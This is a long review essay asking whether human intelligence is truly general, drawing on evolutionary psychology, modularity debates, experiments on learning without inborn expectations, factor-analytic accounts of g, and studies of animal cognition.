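Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that evolution produced general mechanisms because humans and other animals often had to get food and other resources in uncertain and new conditions, where a fixed response would fail. They call general mechanisms "fallible but powerful tools" for such conditions. They give a large role to working memory, which holds a few pieces of information in mind at once. It lets people combine the outputs of different specialised mechanisms and see analogies between situations.

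Satoshi Kanazawa, an evolutionary psychologist, proposed in 2004 that general intelligence is itself a specialised adaptation for solving novel problems. In his account, most problems of hunter-gatherer life recurred, and people had instincts for them. Occasionally something unusual happened, such as lightning setting fire to the bush near a camp, and those who could think of a response were more likely to survive. Modern life is full of unfamiliar problems, so an ability that was once minor now matters a great deal.

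If Kanazawa is right, more intelligent people should do better at novel problems but not at ancient ones. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested this in 2011 by giving 112 people 70 versions of Wason's puzzle. People found the versions about cheating and danger easier, as Cosmides would expect. But those with higher general intelligence did better at these versions too, which counts against Kanazawa's proposal.

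Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan objected in 2006 that Kanazawa confused the g factor with an adaptation. All members of a species normally share an adaptation, so evidence about how people differ is little help in deciding whether general intelligence is one.

A further objection is that selection works only on problems that recur, so it is unclear how it could produce an ability to solve new ones. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, credits this puzzle to Cosmides and Tooby and thinks that Kanazawa sidesteps it, as do Chiappe and MacDonald. He answers that new situations contain relationships that recur. No two bush fires are alike, but causes always come before effects, and similar things tend to behave in similar ways. Selection could therefore have favoured minds that pick up such relationships wherever they occur.

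This seems right, as the coin example shows. Suppose the coin's chance of landing heads changes every generation. An animal born with the estimate 0.73 will usually be wrong, while an animal that counts the flips will do well each time. Because counting helps in every generation, selection can favour it without foresight. Wheeler and Atkinson (2001), in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, tentatively suggest that several related pressures at once could also produce a fairly general mechanism. This doesn't prove that human intelligence evolved this way, but it does answer the claim that it couldn't have.

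### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a Harvard psychologist who studies infants, takes a position between a blank slate and a mind made up entirely of specialised parts. She argues that babies are born with a handful of systems of "core knowledge", which people share with many other animals. These systems deal with objects, other agents and their goals, number, and the shape of the surroundings. She has suggested another for social partners. Each system is specialised and limited, but people differ from other animals in being able to combine them.

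Number is a good example. Six-month-old babies can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, and they can keep exact track of only about three objects. Neither ability gives them an exact idea of seven. On Spelke's account, children get that idea when they learn to count, because the number words connect the two abilities. After that they can count anything, including things that no hunter-gatherer ever saw.

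Spelke and Linda Hermer found another example in the 1990s. They hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, then turned small children around until they lost their sense of direction. The children searched the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite about equally often. These two corners have the same shape, and only the blue wall distinguishes them. Adults used the wall and went to the correct corner. But when they had to repeat recorded speech aloud at the same time, they made the same mistake as the children, which suggested that people need language to combine colour with shape.

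Later work weakened that conclusion. Children used the coloured wall in a bigger room, and adults with clearer instructions used it while repeating speech. Language may help people combine core systems without being necessary. Psychologists also disagree about how much babies know at birth, since much of the evidence is how long babies look at things. Still, core knowledge shows how a general ability can develop from specialised systems.

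### What the modularity debate is about

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "module". Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, complain that critics of evolutionary psychology usually attack modules in Fodor's sense, which have nine typical features, including speed and being closed to information from elsewhere in the mind. Evolutionary psychologists mostly use the word for any mechanism with a particular function.

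Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and argue that the whole debate confuses different levels of analysis. At one level, psychologists describe a person who has beliefs and makes decisions. Fodor's modules belong at this level, since they are the processes that the person can't control or inspect. At the level of mechanism, psychologists describe only parts and their functions. It makes no sense at that level to ask which parts are modules and which belong to the general thinker, because the thinker is made of the parts. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, disagrees and thinks the debate also concerns real questions about how the mind works.

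Both have a point. Pietraszewski and Wertz are right that having a function doesn't make a mechanism narrow. The part of a pocket calculator that adds has one specific function, but it can add sheep, dollars or light years. If "modular" means only "has a function", a completely modular mind could still be fully general. But how many kinds of problem each mechanism can handle remains a factual question. Endress (2019), in *Duplications and domain generality*, reports that people who are good at a computation in one domain aren't necessarily good at it in another, and suggests that some apparently general abilities are really separate copies of one specialised mechanism.

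An ability can also become module-like through practice. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, distinguish abilities that develop automatically with fixed content from those that become automatic as animals and people learn them. A literate adult reads a word at a glance and can't help reading it, yet writing is only about five thousand years old. Speed and automaticity are therefore weak evidence that an ability evolved for its present use.

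### From where a mind came from to what it can do

Cosmides and Tooby firmly believe that people are specialised, but they reject the inference that abilities which evolved for particular problems are useful only for those problems. They write that the problems of hunter-gatherers do not "exhaust the range of problems" that human mechanisms can solve. Arguments for specialisation often make this inference, and Goldfeder and colleagues come close to it when they write that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

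They compare the mind to a toaster, which can also serve as a paperweight or a hand warmer, and argue that nobody would work out how a toaster is built by studying its use as a paperweight. But the number of other uses a thing has depends on how it is built, and some things have far more than a toaster. Human hands evolved to grip and handle objects, and people also use them to play the piano and sign. Reading depends on a patch of the visual system that can't have evolved for it. Reading seems to take over brain tissue that would otherwise help to recognise objects and faces, and the same patch works for Chinese characters as well as for the alphabet.

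A weaker version of the inference still holds. People should do best on problems that resemble the ones their ancestors faced, and worse as the resemblance fades. Cosmides and Tooby give chess, programming and university statistics as examples of tasks the mind did not evolve to do, and they call people's performance at them "generally poor and uneven". That is fair for most people, and it supports LeCun's view that human learning is efficient only for some tasks. But many people who had no instinct for statistics have learned it well enough to teach it, so being slow at it doesn't mean being unable to learn it.

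Lists of human achievements are also biased, because they contain only problems that people have solved. If there are regularities that no human mechanism or combination of mechanisms can detect, nobody would have listed the failure to detect them. Better evidence comes from experiments that remove familiar regularities and measure how well people still learn.

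## How well do people learn when their inborn expectations do not apply?

People who fail at an unfamiliar task may be unable to learn it, or they may just need more practice or a tool such as a pencil. Hassabis assumed enough time and data, so his view of the brain would be weakened if people could not learn the task, but not if they learned it slowly. Slow learning would, however, support LeCun's point about efficiency.

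### A video game without the clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. Then they made versions that removed familiar clues but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

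| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side, so things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
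| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All these visual clues about objects removed | 20 |

Sideways gravity and reversed controls each added about a minute to players' times, much less than being unable to tell what counted as an object. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but when both were plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. In the hardest version players died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

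The players still learned, but slowly. Some of the expectations they had to do without come from experience rather than birth, such as the expectation that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that babies have some notion of an object by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but recognise particular objects quickly only at about a year and a half or later. The expectations that appear earliest were also the ones whose absence slowed players most. This hints at a link, but the ranking covers only four kinds of expectation, and two of them mattered about equally.

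The researchers also tested a learning program that starts with no knowledge of the world and explores using a programmed form of curiosity. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. The program needed about four million actions whether the pictures were familiar or not. People needed about 3,000 with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them. Even without familiar pictures, then, the program needed about six hundred times as many actions as people did. Some of people's advantage may have come from expectations that the new pictures left intact, such as that things fall and that games have goals. The experiment can't show how much came from general learning ability.

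The program did slow down in one version, needing nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its image-recognition network, which has the kind of local wiring that LeCun made famous, so the program also had a built-in expectation.

Prior expectations can also make people do worse. In another small game with a robot and a princess, the experimenters hid rewards in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

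### Short routes and long ones

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. It is hard for computers to solve exactly because the number of possible trips grows so fast with the number of points. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) shows that people do very well when they just look at the points and draw a route.

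| Random points | Possible round trips | Excess over the shortest trip | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 1.7% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | about 6 × 10^16 | 4.1% | 29 seconds |
| 30 | about 4 × 10^30 | 5.0% | 52 seconds |

*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) found that the time continues to rise roughly in proportion to the number of points, up to 120. People don't seem to learn this skill in the laboratory. When Best gave the same people a second set of 20-point problems, they improved by only one percentage point, which could have been chance. He concludes that the strategies are either innate or already well practised. *Perceptual or Analytical Processing?* (Van Rooij, Schactman and colleagues, 2006) compared seven-year-olds, twelve-year-olds and adults, and concluded that perception alone is enough to find good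 routes, although adults seem to improve theirs by reasoning.

*Optimizing and “Pessimizing”* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006) asked people to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest. If people find short routes by using some general spatial intelligence, they should be equally good at finding long ones. They were significantly worse, and did worse even than the simple rule of always going next to the furthest unvisited point.

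The shortest round trip through the corners of a 3-by-4 rectangle follows the edges and is 14 units long. The longest takes both diagonals and the two long sides, crosses itself in the middle, and is 18 units long. The shortest trip through points on a flat page never needs to cross itself, so a dislike of tangled routes helps people look for short trips but misleads them when they look for long ones.

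*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) cites the longest-trip result as evidence that human thinking is highly specialised. The experiment shows that people have a poor instinct for long routes without training, but it doesn't show that they can't learn to find them. The rule that outperformed them is one sentence long, and anyone who hears it can start using it immediately.

A newer variation makes visual judgement less reliable without reversing the goal. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a short round trip through 50 points in two colours, and counted the distance double for moves between colours. Routes were now 3% to 32% longer than the best one. Several people sorted the points by colour and switched only twice, the minimum for a round trip that visits both colours, while one person switched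 22 times on average. The people who did well seem to have worked out how to handle the new rule, as a general ability should allow, but not everyone did.

### A fourth dimension

Chollet also writes that people are good at finding their way in two dimensions, much worse in three, and "effectively unable to handle 4D and higher". Four-dimensional space is a useful test case because no human ancestor ever encountered it. Even the third dimension takes some work to perceive, since each retina receives only a flat picture and people use several cues to see depth (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020).

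In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano gave five adults a four-dimensional computer maze to practise on at home. Besides left and right, up and down, and forward and back, players could turn "hot" or "cold", the names for the two directions along the fourth dimension, which the program tinted red and blue. Each maze had four straight corridors joined by three right-angled bends. At the end, players had to point straight back to the start, which was out of sight, and the program showed them their error in degrees.

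Someone who points at random is off by 90° on average. A player with perfect three-dimensional skills who ignores one corridor is off by 28°, so Aflalo and Graziano counted only errors below that as evidence of four-dimensional ability. After 1.5 to 5.5 hours of practice, four of the five people had average errors of 7.6°, 15.6°, 15.7° and 16.8° in their last ten four-dimensional mazes. Two of them did slightly better than in their last ten three-dimensional mazes. The fifth was still off by 28.1° after more than 3.5 hours, and might have learned with more time or might never have learned.

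It seems a simple trick could explain these scores, although Aflalo and Graziano argue that none could, because every turn mixes the dimensions. After someone turns left, the corridor they came along is on their left, and after they turn hot, it is on their hot side. Each bend in these mazes uses a new dimension, so later turns don't change the result of earlier ones. A player who turned left, then up, then hot can therefore point in a direction that is equal parts backwards, left, up and hot. This ignores the lengths of the corridors, yet it would be off by only about 12° to 15° on average. Only the person who reached 7.6° clearly did better.

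The trick makes it doubtful that the other three could picture four-dimensional space, but it matters less for the dispute about generality. If they used it, they had discovered a fact about four-dimensional geometry with only an error score to guide them.

Other evidence suggests that people can learn to see some four-dimensional relationships. In virtual reality, people with basic geometry have judged the lengths of four-dimensional lines and the angles between them, without being told whether they were right. They seemed to rely on mental images rather than algebra, though the images were primitive and didn't last. *A case study on human learning of four dimensional objects* describes an experienced observer who learned to judge distances between the corners of four-dimensional solids just by watching them move. None of these people handled four dimensions nearly as easily as people walk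 around a house. Still, it is too strong to call people "effectively unable" to do something that several of them learned with an afternoon or two of practice.

### Rewired and inverted senses

LeCun predicted on the AI Podcast that a visual cortex would never learn to see properly through an optic nerve with its fibres in random order. Experiments that disrupt the senses show that brains can adjust to a great deal, but the disruptions have been less severe than the one he described.

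Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on one side of the brains of newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway for hearing. The auditory cortex on that side developed an orderly map of the visual scene. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur reported that the ferrets could use this map. The animals first learned to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. When the experimenters then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though not ones as fine as with normal sight.

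So a part of the brain that evolved for hearing can learn to see, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each part can do only the job it evolved for. But the resulting sight was worse than normal, which suggests that built-in wiring matters too. LeCun could also point out that the ferrets' nerve fibres arrived in roughly their usual order rather than shuffled, so neighbouring points in the scene mostly still reached neighbouring parts of the cortex.

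Inverting goggles also keep neighbouring parts of the image together. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing a lens that turned his view upside down. He was clumsy at first, but by the end many of his movements felt natural. David Linden and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1999 with four people, who wore goggles for six to ten days. They quickly learned to move around and handle things, but the world never came to look upright. People can evidently change how they act on what they see without fully changing how it looks to them.

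Frogs can't do even that. In the 1940s the biologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by half a turn, and the frogs snapped downwards at flies above them and never corrected the mistake. They don't adjust their aim, just as the coin predictor never moves from 0.73, while people with goggles are more like Laplace's rule with a strong prior.

In sensory substitution, a device presents information from one sense through another. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a chair that turned a camera's picture into vibrations at 400 points on a blind person's back. With practice, people recognised faces and everyday objects such as a telephone. Those who controlled the camera themselves began to perceive the objects as in front of them, not on their skin. A later system, Peter Meijer's vOICe, turns pictures into sound by scanning each one from left to right, using higher pitches for higher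 points and louder sounds for brighter ones. People can learn to use it too, though it takes many hours of training and gives much less detail than sight.

These devices show that people can learn to use information in forms their ancestors never received. But points that are close together in the picture are still close together on the skin, or in pitch and time, so users can rely on the same prior as sighted people, which they could not do with LeCun's device.

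The closest evidence on shuffled fibres comes from goldfish, whose optic nerves grow back after a surgeon cuts them. The new connections are only roughly in order at first, but they become more precise because fibres from neighbouring parts of the eye tend to fire together. If a drug silences the nerve, the connections stay rough. The brain can therefore use activity to sort out small errors. It is much less likely to be able to sort out a random shuffle of a million fibres, which would leave many former neighbours centimetres apart. LeCun is probably right that the cortex couldn't learn detailed vision this way, even from infancy. The person might still learn to use what the shuffle preserves, such as overall brightness, and they could see normally if a second device reversed the shuffle.

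### Holding things in mind

Working memory is the clearest case of a limit that practice barely changes. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that it holds closer to four when people can't group the items or repeat them under their breath.

Such a small memory also limits what people can understand at once. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the others. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. People usually get around the limit by breaking a problem into smaller parts, so the researchers chose problems that are difficult to break up.

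Practice can appear to raise working memory capacity. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student who started with a normal memory span could repeat 79 digits after more than 200 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. But when the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. He had learned an effective way to store digits in long-term memory, but his working memory had not grown.

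Chollet's example of a task that needs too much working memory is multiplying two ten-digit numbers. The standard method takes a hundred small multiplications, and most people lose track long before the end. At the Mental Calculation World Cup, experts multiply eight-digit numbers without writing down any intermediate steps, using methods that limit how much they have to remember. With pencil and paper, multiplying ten-digit numbers is tedious, but a patient twelve-year-old can do it.

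## Do correlated test scores show a general intelligence?

The best-known evidence for general intelligence comes from psychologists who give many people the same ordinary tests and compare their scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman published the marks of a group of English schoolboys. Boys who were good at classics also tended to be good at French, with a correlation of 0.83, and even music, with a correlation of 0.63. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and populations, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*.

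Spearman concluded that a single general ability lay behind all the marks. The correlations give Hassabis little support, because they can arise without any general ability. Even if Spearman was right, they are poor evidence about how many kinds of problem people can solve.

### How g comes out of the scores

Suppose many people take four tests (vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mental rotation), and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If we scale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4.

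The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could inflate the result by using bigger weights. The four tests are all alike here, so each has a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is

4 × ¼ × 1 + 12 × ¼ × 0.5 = 2.5

where the first term comes from the tests themselves and the second from the twelve ways of pairing one test with another. Since 2.5 is 62.5% of 4, this "first component" holds 62.5% of the variance. If the tests were unrelated, it would hold only 25%.

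The first component still includes some luck and some skill that matters on only one test. Factor analysis separates these out by treating each score as

score = 0.71 × g + 0.71 × (something specific to that test)

Two tests then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5, as they should, and g accounts for half the variance in each. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) note in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that one factor also accounts for about half of the variance in real human test batteries.

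The calculation works equally well whatever produced the correlations. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two cases. If several cheap thermometers give similar readings in each of many places, a factor analysis of the readings finds temperature, which is real and causes them all. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. g could be a cause of the test scores, like temperature, or only a summary of them, like the index.

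### Four explanations of one pattern

Spearman thought of g as something like temperature. People have more or less of one ability, and they use it on every test.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. If the mind had a hundred small, independent processes and each test drew on a random fifty of them, any two tests would share about 25 processes. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5.

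In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so reasons better, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

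Here x_i is the level of one ability, a_i is how fast it grows, and K_i is the limit it would reach alone, which depends on genes and environment. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

If four abilities have unrelated limits and every M is 0.16, each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5 once everyone has grown up, as in the four-test example. If two people differ only in their limit for vocabulary, by 20 points, the one with the higher limit ends up about 23 points ahead in vocabulary and about 5 points ahead in each of the other three abilities.

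Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. In this theory, a test question usually needs both processes specific to one area, such as language or space, and executive processes, which control attention and keep track of what to do next. Most tests correlate because most need executive processes. But *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, in this theory, no single process is necessary for every question, so there is no general ability. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory also predicts bottlenecks, because a strong language process can make up for another that is weak, but nothing makes up for a weak executive process. For example, a person who keeps forgetting the question will fail both verbal and spatial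 puzzles, even with a large vocabulary.

### What evidence separates them?

Correlations from a single round of testing can't show whether people have a general intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a one-factor model with equal loadings and a mutual-help model with equal interactions predict exactly the same correlations.

One problem for Spearman's explanation is that nobody has found the general ability it proposes. Researchers have suggested mental speed, working memory and brain size, among other things, but the psychologist Franck Ramus notes that each correlates only moderately with g.

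Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended g, raised three objections to Thomson. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must overlap a great deal. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability while sparing the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all of these findings are robust. The third is also hard for Spearman's theory to explain if the damage affects only one test.

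Following people as they grow gives a better test, because the mutual-help model predicts that being good at one thing speeds up learning another. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 whom they had tested twice. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started out reasoning better gained more vocabulary. Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from about the age of three, whereas mutual help should take years to build up the correlations. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan replied that the model doesn't imply what Gignac claimed.

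If all tests depend on one ability, and practice can improve it, then practice should raise scores on every test. But programmes that train working memory mostly improve performance on similar tasks. Similarly, the runner who learned to repeat 79 digits could repeat only about six letters. A defender of g can reply that practice doesn't improve the underlying ability. The mutual-help model also predicts that training one ability will improve others, but only slightly, because weak interactions between abilities are enough to produce the correlations.

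Van der Maas and colleagues think all three older explanations may be partly true, which seems likely. Tests share processes, and abilities help each other to some extent. The case for a single underlying ability rests mostly on correlations that the other two explanations also predict.

Test scores could also correlate if the mind consisted entirely of specialised mechanisms. Ramus points out that the same genes, nutrition and schooling affect many such mechanisms at once. If a harmful mutation slightly impairs the mechanisms for processing both faces and language, people with it will do worse at both. Psychologists can therefore accept both g and Cosmides and Tooby's account of the mind.

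### Differences between people and the range of a species

If everyone suddenly remembered twice as many digits, knew twice as many words, and scored twice as high on every other test, they would be far more capable, but the correlations between scores and the share of the variance due to g would stay the same. So we can't work out from g what people can do. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* calls g "a feature of the population sample" and says it doesn't measure any individual's generality. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly argue that differences in training can explain why some chess players are better than others, but not how anyone plays chess. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) also separates how broadly an AI model performs from any hidden trait behind its scores.

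The choice of tests makes g even less informative about range. If everybody fails a task, such as multiplying two fifty-digit numbers mentally, or everybody passes it, such as recognising their own mother, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. Test designers therefore leave out both kinds of task, which excludes much of what people do best and everything they can't do at all. Chollet adds that psychologists judge a test's validity partly by whether it predicts things that people value, such as success at school.

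Even among humans, a low test score may not mean inability. In 1971 Michael Cole and colleagues described Kpelle people in Liberia who sorted objects by how people use them together rather than by category, as an intelligence test would require. When the researchers asked them to sort the objects as a stupid person would, they easily sorted them by category.

### The comparison with physical fitness

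Chollet argues by analogy with physical fitness that g is not general in an absolute sense. If a group of people were tested on a hundred-metre sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws, he expects that all the results would correlate, so a factor analysis would find a "physical g", or fitness. Yet the fittest person alive can't survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, and although they can also swim, skydive and climb Everest, which Chollet finds remarkable, they are unfit for nearly all of the universe. He argues that human thinking follows "strictly the same pattern".

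The analogy works well against anyone who cites g as proof of generality. No human can breathe under water, however closely sprinting and swimming ability correlate.

Real athletes also fit the comparison fairly well, although the picture is more complicated than Chollet's sketch. In 2002, Raoul Van Damme and colleagues analysed decathlon results and found that some decathletes were better than others overall. Once they allowed for this, athletes who did especially well in events that need explosive power tended to do worse in the 1,500 metres. A general factor can therefore exist alongside specialisation in the same body.

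Chollet's further claim, that human thinking is as specialised as the human body, doesn't follow from the analogy. He lists four places the body is not adapted to: the oceans, the surface of Venus, the atmosphere of Jupiter and interstellar space. People have sent working machines to all four by learning how pressure, heat and orbits work where no human body could go, so in this case at least the mind's range was much wider than the body's. There may still be problems as far beyond human thinking as Venus is beyond the human body. But nobody has a way to measure what share of possible problems people can't solve, as physicists can measure how much of the universe would kill a person.

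### The search for g in other animals

Researchers have reported g in mice many times, which would be big news if g were a sign of general intelligence. In a 2017 review of dozens of animal studies, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found that a common factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences between mice in tasks such as mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger. Mice that score high on this factor also tend to have better working memory and do better at simple reasoning tasks. Training a mouse's working memory raised its scores across the set of tasks, mainly by improving its attention. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) found a common factor across 11 tasks in 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey.

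Even weak correlations can produce percentages that high. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes the usual criterion for g as a single factor to which every task contributes positively and which explains more than 30% of the variation. With five tasks, an average correlation of only 0.125 is enough for the first component to explain 30%. In small samples, chance alone can produce a component that large. If a researcher tests only 16 animals on six unrelated tasks, the first component will typically explain about a third of the variation. One well-known study of New Zealand robins had 16 birds, six tasks and a first component of 34%. In such a small study, it matters more whether all the tasks contribute in the same direction, because six unrelated tasks do so by chance only once in 32 times.

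The correlations themselves are more informative. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) collected 555 of them and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call "relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals". With a correlation that size, an animal's score on one task predicts only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

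The true correlation between abilities may be stronger than the observed one, because animal tests are often unreliable. A bird might do badly one morning because it isn't hungry. If two abilities correlate at 0.5, but repeated scores on each task correlate at only 0.4, the observed correlation between the tasks will be 0.2. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that similar colour-learning tasks were mostly only weakly related in pheasants, with three of six correlations reaching significance. If scores on two versions of nearly the same task are barely correlated, a weak correlation between different tasks is little evidence for or against a shared ability.

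It is also unclear what the common factor is when researchers do find one. In most of the tasks, an animal learns by trial and error which choice brings food, and *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions the proposal that this kind of learning matters more in animal test batteries, while people rely more on working out rules. Hunger or boldness could also raise an animal's scores on every task. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* calls the common factor it found in dogs "presently only a statistical construct" that needs further checks.

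The results for chimpanzees depend on the tests and the analysis. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found no single factor in either group's scores. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one, which remained stable when they retested 86 of them two years later. Nobody takes the children's result as evidence that children lack general intelligence. Many of the tasks were easy for them, which left few differences to correlate.

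Newer studies are just as mixed. Flaim and Blaisdell found a common factor in pigeons. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) found one in wild magpies for three tasks about physical objects, but a social task didn't fit with the others. Mélisande Aellen and colleagues reported in 2021 that cleaner fish, which have complicated social lives, had no g. The fish result counts against a prediction Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch made in reply to Burkart's review. They expected g in most animal species, whether or not the species had domain-general intelligence, because harmful mutations tend to affect several abilities at once. One species can't refute a claim about most species, but the result suggests that a brain can work without producing g.

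### Comparing species with species

Some researchers compare whole species instead of individuals, and call the common factor G. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined results from nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates and found a factor that correctly predicted 85% of the rankings between the groups. Simon Reader and colleagues counted reports of innovation, tool use, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and one factor explained 65% of the variation. Both factors were related to brain size.

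G is more relevant than g to the dispute about generality, because a species with a high G succeeds at more of the tasks than other species do. But Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They point out that researchers who watch a large group of monkeys will see more of every kind of behaviour than those who watch a small one, so species that live in large groups may look cleverer at everything. Leaf-eating primates also tend to live in smaller groups and use fewer tools, so separate adaptations to diet and social life could produce a common factor. Direct tests don't always find a common factor. *A Modular Mind* describes an experiment in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed on particular kinds of task, and no general factor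 explained the differences.

The ranking also depends on which tasks people choose. Arden and Zietsch remark that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". Burkart and colleagues suggest measuring range more directly, by taking an ability that clearly evolved for one purpose and seeing where else the animal can use it. For example, some birds hide thousands of seeds and remember where they put them, and an experimenter can check whether their memory is equally good for things unrelated to food.

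## How does human thinking compare with that of other animals?

Other researchers had already run the kind of check Burkart and colleagues suggest on Clark's nutcracker, a grey bird of the mountains of western North America. Milius's *Where’d I Put That?* reports that one nutcracker buries 22,000 to 33,000 seeds a year in as many as 2,500 places and recovers about two-thirds of them up to 13 months later. Few people could do that from memory. If human intelligence is general, it may seem odd that a bird is better at something as basic as remembering where things are. Other animals have also matched or outperformed people.

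### Seeds, numerals and doors

Russell Balda and Alan Kamil tested nutcrackers and jays in a room with holes in the floor, some filled with sand. A bird buried seeds in the sand and left. The experimenters swept away traces of digging, made sure each hiding place held a seed, and let the bird back in a week later. *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* reports that nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which depend heavily on stored seeds in winter, searched more accurately than scrub jays, which depend on them less. Nutcrackers could still find their seeds after 285 days. Balda also had one of his graduate students hide seeds, and 30 days later the student found about half as many hiding places as a bird usually does. One student is a very small sample, but nobody seems to doubt the result.

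The nutcrackers also remember places well when their own seeds aren't involved. They were good at remembering which holes they had already emptied and where on a screen a spot had lit up. But when the same birds had to remember the spot's colour, they did no better than the jays. They also couldn't find seeds they had watched another nutcracker bury, although pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, could find seeds they had watched their own species bury. Two nutcrackers learned a little over 500 pictures in a memory test, while pigeons can learn about 800. So nutcrackers have an excellent memory for places but not in general.

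Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is the most famous example of an animal outperforming people. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered across a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and had him touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of students both got about 80% of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed close to 80%.

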